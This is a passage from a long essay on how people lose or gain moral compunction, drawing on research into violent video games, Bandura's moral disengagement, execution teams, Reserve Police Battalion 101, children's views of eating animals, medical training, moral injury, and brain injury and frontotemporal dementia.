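These participants were judging companies, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about compunction. Earlier work by Effron and Medha Raj (2020) is closer to people's own conduct. It found that people who had already seen a fake headline thought it less unethical to publish or share it. Most people could easily share a headline themselves, but are in no position to harm animals for a cosmetics firm. Someone who rates that harm 79 instead of 81 still thinks it very wrong. The slaughterman who went from pity to feeling nothing changed far more, and he had been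 doing the killing himself.

### Violent video games

Psychologists have argued longest about whether violent video games desensitize players, and they have published rival meta-analyses. In the best-known one that found harm, Craig Anderson and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of more than 130,000 people and found that violent play was associated with more aggression, less empathy and weaker reactions to violence. The correlation with low empathy and desensitization was a little under 0.2. Christopher Ferguson's 2015 meta-analysis of 101 studies found correlations of only 0.06 with aggression and 0.04 with reduced helpfulness.

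Much of the gap comes from how the two sides treat the same kind of data. Boys play violent games more than girls do and are also more aggressive, so a raw correlation between violent games and aggression partly reflects sex. Ferguson preferred estimates that adjust for such factors, while his critics objected that studies adjust for different factors, so one cannot sensibly average the results. The sides also disagree about the effect of unpublished studies. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's data in 2017 and concluded that selective publication had probably inflated the experimental effects on aggression, though they saw less sign of this in the surveys.

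When responses are measured matters more for judging whether the change lasts. In a 2007 experiment by Nicholas Carnagey, Anderson and Brad Bushman, people who had just played a violent game for 20 minutes had weaker heart-rate and sweating responses to film of real violence than people who had played a nonviolent one. That effect could wear off within hours. Simone Kühn and colleagues had adults play a violent game daily for eight weeks, and Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues had 89 young men play for seven hours over two weeks. Neither team found that brain responses to other people's pain had weakened.

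I don't think the question is settled, and seven hours is very little compared with what a keen player plays in a year. But the evidence for lasting desensitization comes mostly from surveys, and callous people may simply have chosen violent games. Much of the research also concerns children and teenagers. And players know that nobody gets hurt, so they may separate the game from the rest of their lives, much as one slaughterman's hardening seemed limited to the abattoir.

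### Recovery after a pause

Even when repetition clearly dulls a response, the dulling may be temporary. Someone who has stopped hearing a clock tick will often hear it again after a week away. If compunction works like that, a person who stopped lying for six months would find the next lie uncomfortable. If she found that lie as easy as the last one, she would probably have changed in a more lasting way, perhaps in her opinion of lying. The discomfort might also return but wear off faster than it did the first time.

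To find out whether the weakening lasts, researchers would have to measure unease at the start, after many repetitions, and again after months without any. They would also need a comparison group that answered the same questions without the repetitions, since answering more than once can itself change the answers. Nobody seems to have done this for compunction. Garrett and colleagues did not retest anyone after a break of weeks or months.

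Pillai and colleagues provided the first evidence that the effect of repetition on moral judgment lasts at least a day, and they raise the possibility that people become sensitive again. Their schedule came close to testing this. People saw some headlines on days 4, 8 and 12 and others on days 13, 14 and 15, then gave ratings on day 16. If anger returns within a few days, people should have judged the first set more harshly. But the researchers did not compare the two sets, because they differed in spacing as well as in how recently people had seen them.

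It is therefore hard to say what weeks of texts, or an hour in a scanner, imply about a working life. The flattening curve suggests that ten years of exposure would have much less effect than the sum of ten years of two-week effects. But a man who kills cattle every working day never gets a long break, so his indifference could last until he retires even if a long break would reverse it. To find out, researchers could ask slaughtermen who left the trade for a year or two how they felt about killing the first animal when they went back.

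## How self-justification and working roles weaken compunction

Someone with a good enough excuse may feel no compunction even the first time they do something wrong, before repetition has had a chance to dull their reaction. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that people keep to their moral standards largely because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But they condemn themselves only if they see that an act does harm, that they are responsible for it and that its victim matters. Bandura describes eight ways of avoiding those thoughts. The dentist who recommends unnecessary crowns could use every one of them:

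- Moral justification: the extra income keeps the practice open for patients who can't pay.
- Euphemism: she calls the crowns "protective restorations".
- Advantageous comparison: a dentist across town pulls out teeth that he could have saved.
- Displacement of responsibility: the owner of the practice sets the targets.
- Diffusion of responsibility: the hygienist picks the tooth and the receptionist sells the treatment, so she only fits the crown.
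- Ignoring the consequences: she never checks how many of the crowned teeth later need root canals.
- Dehumanization: she thinks of her afternoon patients as "four molars and a bridge".
- Blaming the victim: they wouldn't be in her chair if they had flossed.

Bandura considers the combination of justification, euphemism and comparison the most powerful of these, because it can make people proud of conduct they would once have condemned.

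Some of the best evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When the victim was out of sight in another room, 65 per cent of participants went on to the highest voltage, compared with 30 per cent when they had to press the victim's hand onto a shock plate themselves. The two groups presumably had similar standards, so the difference must come from how hard it was to ignore the suffering. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, people chose stronger shocks when they decided as a group, and when they had heard the recipients described as animals.

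In Bandura's theory, a person keeps the moral standard but stops applying it. The dentist still thinks overtreatment is wrong, and would say so if another practice did it to her mother. This is the main difference from habituation, which weakens the feeling itself a little each time. A habituated reaction might return after a long break, whereas a disengaged one should return when the excuse fails, for example if the owner drops the targets and the dentist notices that she is still recommending the crowns.

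In real cases it is hard to separate the effects of self-justification and practice. Bandura quotes a prison guard who strapped condemned men's legs to the chair at 126 executions by gas. The guard said the strapping never bothered him, but at first he thought about it when he got home. Later those thoughts went away, and "at last, it was just another job". He also insisted that he "wasn't the executioner" and described his $35 fee as a lot of money for "baby-sitting". We can't tell whether his excuses or his practice did more to make the thoughts go away. Bandura expects the two to work together, with people doing milder things until their self-reproach fades and then moving on to worse ones.

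### Prison staff who carry out executions

In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) tested the theory in prisons in three Southern US states. They compared execution teams, support teams who comfort the families of the victim and of the condemned prisoner, and guards not involved in executions. The execution teams went furthest in justifying the death penalty, denying personal responsibility and dehumanizing prisoners. The support teams rejected such ideas even more firmly than the uninvolved guards did.

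Prison staff's disengagement seems to have depended more on what they had to do in an execution than on how near they were to it. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New resource Stanford psychologists study impact of executions on prison staff* describes interviews with nearly 250 people and summarizes the result as more disengagement the closer staff are to the execution. That is a little too simple, because the support teams were closer to it than ordinary guards but less disengaged.

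It is less clear that the job changed anyone. People who already approved of executions may have been more willing to join the team. Bandura says in an encyclopedia entry, *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, that support staff become more disengaged as they take part in more executions and hear families describe the murders. But he doesn't say whether the researchers followed the same people over time. If they compared newcomers with veterans, the veterans may have been more disengaged only because the staff who couldn't bear the work had left.

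The questions create another difficulty, because the researchers treated the belief that the Bible or public safety justifies executions as a form of disengagement. An officer who has believed this since childhood may never have had a standard against executions to switch off, or felt any compunction about them. The best evidence that officers lost compunction is what some of them said about themselves. One recalled that his first execution had upset him and the next two or three had not, and added, "It affected me that it didn't affect me." He still had a standard by which his own calm seemed wrong.

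Earlier, as a student, Osofsky had interviewed 50 staff at Angola prison in Louisiana and found more distress. According to Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*, several officers felt very anxious about helping to kill someone, and many worried about their own salvation. One said he never slept the night after an execution. The staff generally said they saw prisoners as people, not monsters. Some said they stopped thinking about an execution once they left the prison, but Osofsky suspected they were suppressing their feelings.

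The two sets of findings may be compatible. The officers who talked to prisoners several times a day had got to know them, while each member of the six-man strapdown team was responsible for one part of the body. People can also believe an excuse and still feel guilty. A questionnaire about justifications can show which ones people accept, but not how well they work. Little other research is available for comparison because, as Chiappetta and Johnson note in *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, researchers struggle to get access to execution teams.

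### A police battalion in occupied Poland

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, traces how the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 changed over months. The battalion had just under 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from the Hamburg area. On 13 July 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. Trapp was visibly distressed and said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. Browning estimates that another 10 to 20 per cent of those in the firing squads dropped out or found ways to avoid shooting. The rest killed about 1,500 people, and many came back shaken and drank heavily.

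The work then became easier. At the next large massacre, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting. The battalion also forced tens of thousands of people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others killed them. By the autumn, officers usually had enough volunteers for the small patrols that went into the woods to find and shoot Jews in hiding. By the end of 1943, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 people, though a minority of the men had kept avoiding the shooting.

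Browning explains this partly by habituation and the division of labour, but gives conformity a large role, because a man who refused left the killing to his comrades. Some men also justified the killing on the first day. One said he had shot only children, because the man next to him was shooting their mothers and a child couldn't survive without its mother.

Daniel Goldhagen read the same legal records and disagreed. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), he argued that the men shared a hatred of Jews that made the killing seem right to them. If so, they were upset at Józefów by the blood rather than by a sense of doing wrong, and they later lost their disgust, having had little compunction to lose. Bandura cites Goldhagen and suggests that hatred within a culture makes self-condemnation easier to switch off. But if the hatred is deep enough, the person's standards never protected the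 victims, so there is no self-condemnation to switch off.

We cannot tell from the records how many of the men felt hatred and how many felt distress. Most of the testimony comes from interrogations in the 1960s, when suspects had good reason to exaggerate their distress and to hide any hatred, which could help to convict them of murder. Goldhagen therefore discounted statements in which men excused themselves. Browning objected that this leaves mainly the evidence that suits Goldhagen's case. Most of those who refused to shoot said they were too weak to do it, which could mean that they were squeamish or that they didn't want to reproach their comrades. But one lieutenant told his superiors beforehand that he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children, and they gave him other duties. So at least some of the men could see the killing as wrong, and Browning's account seems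 more plausible for them.

### Farm animals

A much more ordinary loss of concern may happen to most people who grow up eating meat. In *The Development of Speciesism*, McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022) asked 479 people in Britain how humans should treat various animals and whether it is all right to eat them.

| | Children (about 10) | Young adults (18–21) | Adults (29–59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well people should treat dogs (1–5) | 4.64 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
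| How well people should treat pigs (1–5) | 4.49 | 3.97 | 4.17 |
| How acceptable it is to eat animals (1–6) | 3.35 | 4.21 | 4.06 |
| Sorted a farm animal as food rather than a pet | 51% | 67% | 80% |

All three groups wanted dogs treated very well. Children wanted pigs treated about as well as humans, while both older groups wanted pigs treated clearly less well than humans. The older groups still cared about pigs, since even the young adults' average rating for them was close to 4 out of 5. In *Children less likely than adults to see farm animals as food*, a news release from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, McGuire also warns against concluding that adults don't care about animals.

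The sorting task is weaker evidence. The instructions told participants to choose "food" if people eat what is in the picture and "pet" if people keep it as one, so children may have chosen differently from adults because they knew less about farming. Still, adults who chose "food" for the animal tended to give animals less moral weight in general (a correlation of 0.25), while children showed no such link. This is consistent with adults using the label "food" to avoid thinking about the animal, though the correlation is modest and can't show which came first.

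When choosing between lives, children also give humans less priority than adults do. In one earlier study summarized by TABLE, a forum for debate about food systems, most children would save ten pigs rather than one human, while adults would sacrifice as many as 100 pigs to save the human. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) used similar dilemmas about humans and monkeys in the United States and Spain and found the same pattern. The difference may partly reflect growing concern for people as well as shrinking concern for animals, since young adults in the British study favored slightly better treatment of humans than children favored.

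None of these studies followed anyone from childhood to adulthood. Today's 10-year-olds have grown up with more vegetarian food and talk of animal welfare than their parents did, and may still think the same way at 40. If individuals do change, most of the change probably happens before they are adults, because the young adults were slightly less concerned about pigs than people twice their age. McGuire and colleagues had planned to include adolescents, but the coronavirus lockdown prevented it.

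*Values Over Virtues* (2025) tries to explain how the change could happen. It argues that children learn to weigh their concern for animals against the importance people attach to food. Participants heard stories in which someone eats an animal, either on a special occasion such as Christmas or on an ordinary day. According to the University of Exeter's *How cultural traditions like Christmas makes eating meat more acceptable to children*, the first study included 429 people aged eight or over, and the second included 168 children between four and seven. Children accepted the meal more readily when the story stressed the occasion, and more often defended it by appealing to tradition. Adolescents and adults accepted it either way.

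The children's answers are a good example of moral justification, since a valued purpose made the same act more acceptable. The lead researcher, Alex Carter, thinks that after enough such meals people no longer need the occasion as a reason. This is a plausible guess about how individuals change, but it is based on differences between age groups.

Some children may also never have objected to meat, because they had not connected it with animals. *Why children moralise harm to animals but not meat* (Piazza, Simpson and McGuire, 2023) suggests that children's moral views, their eating and their knowledge of where food comes from can be disconnected. A six-year-old who loves pigs and eats sausages may never have felt compunction about sausages. When she learns what they are made of, she could feel it for the first time, and then either change her diet or find a way to stop minding.

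### Medical students

Medical training puts adults in a new role for several years. Chris Feudtner, Dimitri Christakis and Nicholas Christakis (1994) surveyed students at six Pennsylvania medical schools about their time on the wards. Of the 665 who replied, 58 per cent said they had done something they thought unethical, and 62 per cent believed that at least some of their ethical principles had eroded. Students were more than twice as likely to report this erosion if they had acted improperly to fit in with the team or for fear of a poor evaluation.

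"Ethical erosion" may be the wrong name for what these students described. Two-thirds of them had felt bad or guilty about something they had done, so they still felt compunction at least some of the time. Someone who notices that her principles have slipped is still judging herself by them. The survey also had a response rate of only 36 per cent and relied on students' own impressions of how they had changed.

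Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues (2009) gave an empathy questionnaire to 456 students at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia when they arrived and at the end of each year, though many did not complete it every time. The average score held steady for two years, fell in the third, when students begin working mainly with patients, and had not recovered by graduation. Many people took this as proof that working in hospitals hardens young doctors.

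Jerry Colliver and colleagues (2010) replied that reports of the decline were "greatly exaggerated". They re-examined 11 studies, converted the results back to the five-, seven- or nine-point scale used for each question, and found an average fall of about 0.2 of a point. On Hojat's questionnaire, which has 20 questions answered on a seven-point scale, that would lower the total score by four points, within a possible range of 20 to 140. They also pointed out that many students had not responded, and doubted that self-ratings show how a doctor treats patients.

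Later evidence mostly supports them on the size of the drop. Hojat and colleagues (2020) compared 10,751 students at American osteopathic medical schools and found that those in the clinical years scored only 0.13 standard deviations lower than those in the earlier years. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student from the earlier years would outscore one from the clinical years about 54 times in 100. Karen Smith and colleagues (2017) followed students in Chicago and found that scores on Hojat's questionnaire fell while some other measures of empathy improved.

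Empathy is different from compunction. Hojat's questions are largely about how much a patient's feelings matter in medical care, and a student could come to think that those feelings matter less while feeling as bad as ever about lying to a patient. The third year may well change how some students feel about wrongdoing, but a small average fall in empathy scores is poor evidence that it does.

### Moral injury

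Some people feel more compunction after wrongdoing. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay wrote in the 1990s about Vietnam veterans who were hurt most by a sense that their commanders had betrayed what was right. Psychologists call this moral injury. Brett Litz and colleagues (2009) widened the idea to cover the lasting harm that people can suffer after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing things that violate their deepest moral beliefs. Typical signs are guilt, shame and an inability to forgive oneself.

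Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) studied 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq, 40 per cent of whom reported killing someone or being responsible for a death. The soldiers who reported this had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, drank more and were angrier, even after the researchers adjusted for combat exposure. This suggests that killing does damage beyond the danger of combat, but not necessarily through guilt. Blair Wisco and colleagues (2017) asked a national sample of American combat veterans about this more directly. About 11 per cent were troubled by having violated their own morals, and about a quarter by what others had done.

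These figures don't measure how often wrongdoing leads to moral injury, because nobody knows how many of the other 89 per cent had done something they might have felt guilty about. Some had probably done nothing wrong, and others may have morally disengaged. Moral injury can also occur without wrongdoing, since soldiers can feel intense guilt over deaths they could not have prevented.

Moral injury may not increase compunction in general. A veteran may be haunted by one shooting at a checkpoint and feel no unusual guilt about other wrongs. Shay describes men who lost all restraint after a betrayal or the death of a friend, so the same war could leave a man with too much guilt about one act and too little about another. Don Cabana is a clearer case of someone who gained compunction. Dwyer, in *Death penalty can be hard those who carry it out*, describes him as a conservative prison warden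 who first presided over an execution in 1987. He had become close to one of the men he put to death that year, and he later campaigned against the death penalty.

### Why some people harden and others don't

Contact with victims seems to make hardening more difficult. Milgram's participants obeyed less when they had to touch the victim, and one executioner said that not knowing the prisoners let him do his job. But contact is not enough to prevent hardening. The men of Battalion 101 shot people at point-blank range, and the American soldiers who killed some 500 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam could see whom they were killing. Bandura contrasts those soldiers with Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who arrived during the massacre, ordered his gunner to fire on the Americans if they attacked the survivors, and helped fly about a dozen villagers to safety. The sight of a terrified woman with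 a baby and another child moved him to act. He later went back and rescued a two-year-old boy who was holding on to his dead mother, and said that he had a son of about that age at home.

One difference between Thompson and the soldiers at My Lai is that he had not killed any of the villagers. He could call the killings murder without accusing himself, but a soldier who had been shooting for an hour could not. This may be why small first steps matter, because people find it harder to admit that something is wrong once they have done it. The same reasoning may apply to Trapp's offer to excuse men from the shooting at Józefów. Few accepted, but those who stepped out before it began had less to justify afterwards.

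Other people's approval probably matters too. An execution is easier to see as a duty when the warden, the courts and most of the neighbours see it that way. In Bandura's entry on executions, one staff member says that having the whole country worried about the death penalty is more stressful than the execution itself. A soldier who goes home may similarly leave behind everyone who shared his reasons, and find that his family can't see why he did it. If so, guilt could appear years after the act, without new facts or any change in the person's standards.

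Character must also play some part, since people in the same squad or prison react differently. People with a weak moral identity may find excuses easier to accept, as in the research on escalation. But researchers have mostly studied executioners, policemen and soldiers after the event, when it is hard to tell whether they had hardened or had always been that way.

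## Loss of moral concern after brain injury and dementia

Brain injury and dementia can reduce an adult's moral concern even if the person was never persuaded to care less, never got used to causing harm and never made excuses for it. This makes patients a useful comparison with executioners and soldiers, whose loss of compunction could have several causes. The change often has an approximate date, and relatives can describe what the person was like before. But brain damage rarely affects conscience alone. Patients may also become impulsive, apathetic or bad at planning, so a family who find a drawer full of unpaid bills can't easily tell whether the cause is a loss of moral concern or one of these other changes.

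### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the front of the brain, roughly above and between the eyes. Tumours, strokes and blows to the head can damage it. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review cases going back decades in which patients became callous and irresponsible after such damage, although their intellect was normal or nearly normal on standard tests. Neurologists now often call this acquired sociopathy.

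The best-known patient, E.V.R., was a successful, happily married accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from this area when he was 35. Afterwards he could not keep a job, went bankrupt in a reckless business venture and divorced twice. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) tested whether he had forgotten how people ought to behave. They asked him to think of ways out of awkward social situations and to predict the consequences of various acts, and they gave him Kohlberg's moral interview. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that after listing many sensible options, E.V.R. said he still wouldn't know what to do.

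Damasio and two colleagues had proposed an explanation in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically* (1990). They suggested that healthy people considering an act feel some of the bodily reaction that punishment or reward once gave them in a similar situation, and that patients with the injury still know the facts but no longer have this reaction to them. To test this, the researchers measured how much patients' skin sweated. The patients responded normally to simple stimuli such as a loud noise, but not to disturbing pictures. One patient said he could tell that the pictures should upset him, but they didn't.

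If a patient responds to his own wrongdoing in the same way, he has lost compunction but kept the standard. E.V.R.'s history is weak evidence of this, because he mainly ruined himself. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. A man who invests his savings with a bad partner has shown poor judgment, but he may have as many scruples as before.

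Injuries in infancy seem to do more moral damage. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults in their early twenties. One had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had been operated on for a tumour at three months. Both lied constantly, stole, threatened or attacked people and neglected their own children, and neither showed any guilt. They had grown up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings. Unlike E.V.R., they also did badly on Kohlberg's interview, where they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as a child of about ten might.

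The natural explanation is that E.V.R. had learned the rules and practised them for decades before his injury, whereas these two patients never learned them properly. Two patients are little evidence, although the only two comparable cases on record at the time also had lifelong problems. Anderson and colleagues had the impression that people injured as adults felt more guilt than these two did, but they had not measured this difference, which is the comparison that matters most for compunction.

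Accounts of such injuries usually start with Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his head. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote twenty years later that Gage had become fitful, profane and impatient of advice, and that his friends found him "no longer Gage". Later writers portrayed him as a liar, a drunk and a drifter. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan reviewed the few pages of first-hand evidence and found little support for this. Gage also drove stagecoaches in Chile for about seven years, a job that required him to be reliable and to get on with passengers, so he may have largely recovered. Researchers disagree about whether the rod damaged both frontal lobes or only the left. Harlow described a rude and unsteady man but didn't say whether Gage felt bad about anything he did.

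### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia destroys cells in the frontal and temporal lobes, and often begins in middle age. In its behavioural variant, personality and conduct change first, while memory may stay fairly good. One symptom is a loss of sympathy or empathy. For example, a man in the early stages might step over his wife after she falls and ask when lunch will be ready. Doctors look for this and five other features, and need to find three of the six to make a tentative diagnosis.

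Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) compared 28 people who had frontotemporal dementia with 28 who had Alzheimer's disease. Sixteen of those with frontotemporal dementia and two of those with Alzheimer's had committed what the researchers called sociopathic acts, such as assaults, unwanted sexual advances and traffic offences. In interviews, the sixteen knew what they had done and that it was wrong. They said they were sorry, but they didn't act on it or seem concerned about the consequences. A guilt questionnaire like Cohen's might therefore miss their loss, because they could still answer as a remorseful person would. They also said they couldn't stop themselves, so poor self-control may explain the acts better than indifference does.

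Two larger studies used medical records. In 2015, Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for signs of crime that began during the illness. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2019), by Liljegren and another team, used the records of 220 Swedish patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed by examining the brain after death. The review *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports that, among the Swedish patients who offended, 82 per cent of those with frontotemporal dementia did so repeatedly, compared with 53 per cent of those with Alzheimer's.

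| Study | How researchers chose the patients | Offended: frontotemporal dementia | Offended: Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendez and colleagues (2005) | 28 with each disease, assessed by interview | 57% | 7% |
| Liljegren and colleagues (2015) | Records of a specialist clinic | 37% (behavioural variant) | 8% |
| Liljegren and colleagues (2019) | Records of patients with a post-mortem diagnosis | 42% | 15% |

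In *Criminal minds in dementia*, Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025) pooled 14 studies and found average offending rates of 53 per cent for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia and 12 per cent for Alzheimer's. The studies covered 236,360 people, but only 339 of them had a separate diagnosis of the behavioural variant. Offending was also defined broadly enough to include urinating in public and speeding, and most of the offences were minor.

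The high figures partly reflect how patients enter the studies. Specialist clinics see people whose behaviour has alarmed somebody, and doctors diagnose the behavioural variant partly because of bad behaviour. A post-mortem diagnosis removes the second problem but not the first. Police records depend less on who gets referred to a clinic. Schroeter and colleagues describe research on about 90,000 Finns which found that people with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's committed more crimes than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. Afterwards, their offending fell by up to half. This was probably because relatives took away the car keys and watched them more closely, or because the patients became too ill to offend. Their consciences are unlikely to have recovered, since both diseases get worse over time.

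An offence need not involve any moral change either. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* lists unpaid bills and accidents in confusing traffic as typical offences by people with Alzheimer's. Someone who forgets to pay a bill may still feel ashamed when reminded.

### Injuries that came before crimes

Few people turn to crime after a brain injury. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature and found 17 patients for whom the timing suggested a connection between the injury and the crimes. Fifteen had no record of offending before the injury, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape and murder.

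Recovery after treatment is especially good evidence that the injury was responsible. In 2003, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who began making sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew that it was wrong and tried to hide it. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on his frontal lobe, and his urges went away after surgeons removed it. The urges came back the following year, and the tumour had regrown. His desires and self-control seem to have changed, but he never stopped thinking of his conduct as unacceptable.

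The injuries in the 17 cases were in many places, and at least seven did not extend into the ventromedial or neighbouring orbital cortex. Darby and colleagues used a technique called lesion network mapping to look for something the injuries had in common. They started with brain scans of healthy people at rest. For each patient, they marked the injured spot on the healthy brains and found the regions where activity rose and fell with activity at that spot. They then overlaid the 17 maps.

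All 17 injured spots were connected to the same parts of the orbital cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. This network overlapped with areas that are active when healthy people make moral decisions, weigh rewards or work out what someone else is thinking. It did not overlap with areas linked to empathy or self-control, which is surprising given how the dementia patients behave. Another 23 cases, in which it was less clear that the injury came first, gave almost the same result.

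The method has serious limits. Nobody scanned the patients' own connections or measured their empathy. Seven of the 17 were injured before they were 18, so not all of them were adults who lost an established conscience. The cases came from published reports, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors rarely write up a patient whose injury did not lead to crime. One of Darby's co-authors, Michael Fox, accepted that they did not yet know how well the network predicts offending (Harvard University's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017)). It probably does not predict offending very well. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, a later study of patients who had become aggressive, 22 of the 47 whose injuries were connected to a similar network had no reported crime.

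Researchers now also dispute whether lesion network mapping works at all. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) re-examined data from several studies and found that addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy produced very similar networks. According to The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, they concluded that the method's mathematics tends to produce nearly the same map for any condition, but researchers who use the method disagree. Darby and colleagues did compare their cases with 63 injuries that had caused other symptoms, and found a difference. This partly answers the criticism, but the difference could simply reflect that over half of their patients had frontal injuries. The 17 cases remain good evidence that brain damage can lead to crime, though it is much less certain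 that the damage does so through a single moral network.

### Whether moral judgment survives

Many philosophers accept motivational internalism, the view that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Adina Roskies (2003) argued that patients like E.V.R. are counterexamples, because they make normal moral judgments but lack the bodily responses that usually accompany motivation. If she is right, these patients have kept the judgment component of Rest's four-component model but lost the motivation component.

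E.V.R.'s interview, the dementia patients who knew their acts were wrong, and research on selfish choices all support this reading. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes someone injured early in childhood who thought it fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. But in the study it reports on, by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014), people injured as adults rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did.

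Other experiments suggest that judgment changes as well. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people who had suffered ventromedial damage as adults. In one dilemma, they had to say whether they would smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing a group of people in hiding. Although the patients gave ordinary answers to less upsetting dilemmas, they were more willing than others to do this kind of harm to save lives. Darby and colleagues note the same tendency in frontotemporal dementia. Liane Young and colleagues (2010) found that patients with ventromedial damage were also unusually lenient in judging failed attempts to harm someone, such as a poisoning that doesn't work.

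Their moral sensitivity may suffer too. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 such patients were worse than healthy people at reading emotions from nonverbal cues. A patient who misses these cues may not notice that a remark has hurt a friend, and so have no reason to ask whether it was wrong.

The patients' normal answers may also not be quite normal judgments. A person who loses colour vision at 40 can still tell you that tomatoes are red, because he learned it when he could see colour. E.V.R. may likewise have been repeating what he had learned when he answered questions about stealing a drug. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) make the more practical objection to Roskies that the patients were tested in a quiet room, on questions about imaginary people. Nobody asked them what they thought of their own conduct when they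 were about to do something wrong, so we don't know that they judged it wrong and went ahead anyway.

The evidence fits neither reading perfectly. People injured as adults mostly keep their general knowledge of right and wrong, which makes it likely that a person can have moral knowledge without the feeling that usually accompanies it. But some of their verdicts also change, mainly where healthy people rely on a strong reaction against doing harm. We would expect this mixture if feelings help people to judge as well as to act, as the research on repeated reports of wrongdoing suggests. The evidence doesn't refute internalism, because a defender can say that the patients have lost sincere judgment in the cases where they have lost motivation. Refuting it would require a patient who condemns a particular act of his own, means it, and feels no reluctance at all. The teacher with the tumour comes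 close to meeting the first two conditions, but he may well have felt reluctant and been overwhelmed.

### Whether it is still the same person

Relatives often say that someone with frontotemporal dementia is not the person they knew. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives of patients with neurodegenerative diseases and found that relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia had the strongest sense that the patient's identity had changed. *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity* (Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young, 2016) reports that moral loss was associated with a perceived change of identity in this survey, but amnesia was not. In Strohminger and Nichols's earlier experiments on imaginary cases, people also thought losing honesty or empathy would change someone more than losing memories would.

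The gap between moral beliefs and memories is not always so clear. Heiphetz and colleagues asked 103 adults how much they would change if a pill altered one part of their mind. The average answer was 41 per cent for widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether murder is wrong, and 36 per cent for memories, but the difference was not significant.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018) object that these studies measure similarity, not identity. A man who loses his conscience in an accident is very unlike his old self, but he still owes his old debts. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, replied with an experiment. They reasoned that if people thought only about similarity, people would still feel the same duties to a loved one who had changed. Participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of someone close to them and a stranger,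 and there was only enough medicine to save one of the two patients. When both patients had lost their consciences, 23 per cent of participants would save neither, compared with 5 per cent when both had lost their memories.

In a second experiment, about which patient to care for at home, the difference between losing morals and losing memories was no longer significant. Even the first result has another explanation, since people may feel that they owe less to a husband who no longer cares whether they are tortured, without doubting that he is their husband.

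## How adults acquire new moral concerns

Adults also come to see things as right or wrong that they once thought morally neutral, a process the psychologist Paul Rozin called moralization. For example, many people now think dropping litter is wrong, though it was once a question of tidiness.

In the 1990s, Rozin and two colleagues surveyed vegetarians and found that those who avoided meat for moral reasons felt more disgust at the thought of eating it than those who avoided it for their health. Disgust may have turned the first group against meat, or they may have started to find meat disgusting once they thought eating it was wrong. To find out which comes first, researchers have to question people repeatedly, starting before they object to eating meat.

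### Coming to object to meat

*Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of how people come to see an issue as moral. The first followed students through an introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto. Their professor often talked about cruel experiments on animals, and about evidence that the animals people eat can remember events and cooperate. Students also had to write a short piece on whether humans should eat meat.

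In the other two studies, the researchers replaced the course with videos of suffering farm animals. American meat-eaters watched the videos in three sessions over about a month and filled in a questionnaire before, between and after the sessions. The third study included only frequent meat-eaters who said that eating meat was "not at all" immoral.

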